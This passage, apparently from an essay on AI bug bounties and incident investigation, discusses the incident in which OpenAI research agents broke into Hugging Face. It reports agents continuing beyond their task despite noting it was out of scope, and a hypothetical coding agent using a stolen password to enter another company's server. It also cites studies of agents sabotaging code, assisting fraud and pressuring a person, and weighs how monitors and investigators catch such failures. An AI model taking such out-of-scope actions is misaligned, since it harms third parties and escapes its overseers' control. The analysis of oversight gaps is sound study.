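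Some agents noted in their reasoning that Hugging Face was probably outside their task but continued anyway. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI concluded that the incident was as much an alignment failure as a security failure. Bug bounties usually treat the two separately and pay mainly for security problems.

### Would an outsider get paid for reporting it?

No bounty could have caught the incident early, because outsiders had no access to the research model. A similar failure in a product is a fairer way to judge bounties. Suppose Brackwater's engineer asks a commercial coding agent to repair a program that keeps failing a test. The agent can't fix it, so it finds another company's password on a public web page, logs in to that company's server and searches it for a solution. Nobody planted an instruction to do this, and the engineer didn't ask for anything like it.

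The table assumes in each row that the agent is a product of the developer that runs the bounty.

| Programme | Would it pay? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's safety bounty | Perhaps, up to $7,500 | It covers harmful actions by agents but demands a reproducible, fixable flaw |
| OpenAI's security bounty | No, unless a flaw in OpenAI's systems let the agent out | It excludes model behaviour |
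| Google's AI bounty | Probably not | It pays for attacks on a victim and excludes alignment issues |
| Anthropic's public security bounty | No, unless a flaw in Anthropic's systems let the agent out | It covers technical flaws in those systems |
| Both companies' biology programmes | No | They pay for answers to forbidden questions |

OpenAI comes closest to covering the case. Its clause accepting reports of other harmful actions by its agents doesn't mention an attacker, but the detailed rules quoted by ITPro require an issue that an attacker could abuse. The engineer could try to satisfy both by showing that a malicious user can cause a break-in just by giving the agent an impossible task, but that would be a somewhat different problem from the one she saw.

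She would also find the agent's behaviour hard to reproduce. She can't lawfully let the agent break into the other company again, so she would have to build a copy of the server and hope that the agent behaves the same way there. Such behaviour may also be rare. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found actions outside the intended scope in 10 of 122 test runs (about 8%), according to Scientific American. If the engineer's agent misbehaved at that rate, there would be a 65% chance that she wouldn't see the behaviour in five repeat runs.

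OpenAI's 50% threshold is for prompt injection, so it may not apply to her report, but an inconsistent result would still weaken her case. According to the forum post, OpenAI accepts attacks that work only sometimes if their impact is high, but the researcher has to prove that the result wasn't a fluke.

If the agent had escaped through a serious flaw in OpenAI's own servers, OpenAI could pay a base reward of $30,000 for that flaw and nothing for the agent's tendency to exploit it. Yet fixing the flaw wouldn't remove the tendency, and the agent might look for another way out.

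This gap is only weak evidence that the companies don't care about such behaviour. A company that cares may still offer nothing because reports are hard to check and rarely lead to a quick repair. Outsiders also can't see much of what happened. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw reasoning, which OpenAI normally hides from customers.

### Internal teams and invited investigators

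The companies can reasonably reply that people with better access look for these failures. Internal teams can read an agent's reasoning and repeat a test thousands of times. Embedded evaluators, outside examiners who work inside a company, can do some of this without depending on the company for a salary.

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), a study with co-authors from Anthropic, describes agents that sabotaged code and assisted fraud in experiments. Most of the out-of-scope actions that the AI Security Institute found came from Anthropic's Mythos 5. In the most serious case, a Mythos agent tried to get a real person to accept its code. The institute noticed this by monitoring network traffic, without any bounty.

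The Hugging Face incident is also evidence against relying on internal teams alone. One of OpenAI's teams saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet in late May. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym test, but those on call advised that the test didn't need to stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several such signs. The company had the information and access, but the leaders who handled the July outage didn't understand what the message board meant.

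Invited outsiders are also limited, because the company decides what they examine. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI. OpenAI asked them to examine the period from July 7 to 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The investigators say the period formally began on June 26, but almost every transcript they read was from July 7 or later. Their scope excluded the earlier problems in training, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned fixes.

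OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, though they say they noted any important removals. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free API credits, almost nine times the maximum cost of six safety rewards. The credits cost OpenAI less than their listed price, but the comparison suggests that a company's spending on investigations may reveal more about its priorities than its bounty does.

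Neither group can replace reports from customers about products in wide use. Suppose an agent breaks into a stranger's server once in every 100,000 tasks. A team that runs 10,000 tests has about a 90% chance of never seeing this happen. If customers give the agent ten million tasks, it will happen about 100 times. Some of those customers will notice, and a small reward might persuade them to save the evidence and write to the developer. The reply therefore works well for unreleased models, which outsiders can't see, but not for rare failures in products.

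Legal duties may not fill the gap either. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that Europe's incident-reporting rules may not cover the internal model that did most of the work.

### The charge of public relations

Critics have accused companies of adopting both kinds of rule for show. Amodei accused OpenAI of "safety theater," and Hegseth made a similar complaint about Anthropic. OpenAI can point to its filters in response, and Anthropic can answer that good publicity would not be worth losing its Pentagon business over two clauses.

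OpenAI's handling of the Hugging Face investigation drew a similar complaint. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, accused the company of imposing very restrictive terms and then taking full credit for an independent inquiry. The commenter wanted investigators to have the access and editorial freedom of the US agency that investigates plane crashes, by law if necessary.

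The investigators were more positive. Wijk and colleagues write that OpenAI invited them back twice to fill gaps in their data, and they call the exercise an excellent precedent. They stand by their conclusions, but admit that some of their decisions about drafting and redaction were influenced by not wanting to discourage other companies from inviting investigators. This admission makes their findings easier to trust, but it also supports the reader's case for investigators who don't need an invitation. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents, and that these could take weeks or months.

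The forum post calls the existing safety bounties too narrow and suggests that OpenAI may reject reports to save money, but says it is more likely that OpenAI paid for only six reports because its systems were already fairly robust. Too few people may also have known about the programme. OpenAI says it doesn't pay for reports of forbidden content because models are difficult to repair, but that doesn't explain why it has paid so few rewards for hijacked agents, which the programme does cover.

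Outsiders can't choose between these explanations because OpenAI doesn't publish which safety reports it rejected or why. The forum post proposes that developers publish real examples of accepted and rejected reports, without details that would help an attacker. This would cost little money but could embarrass a company that had rejected good reports, so it would be better evidence that a company treats researchers fairly than another increase in the maximum reward.
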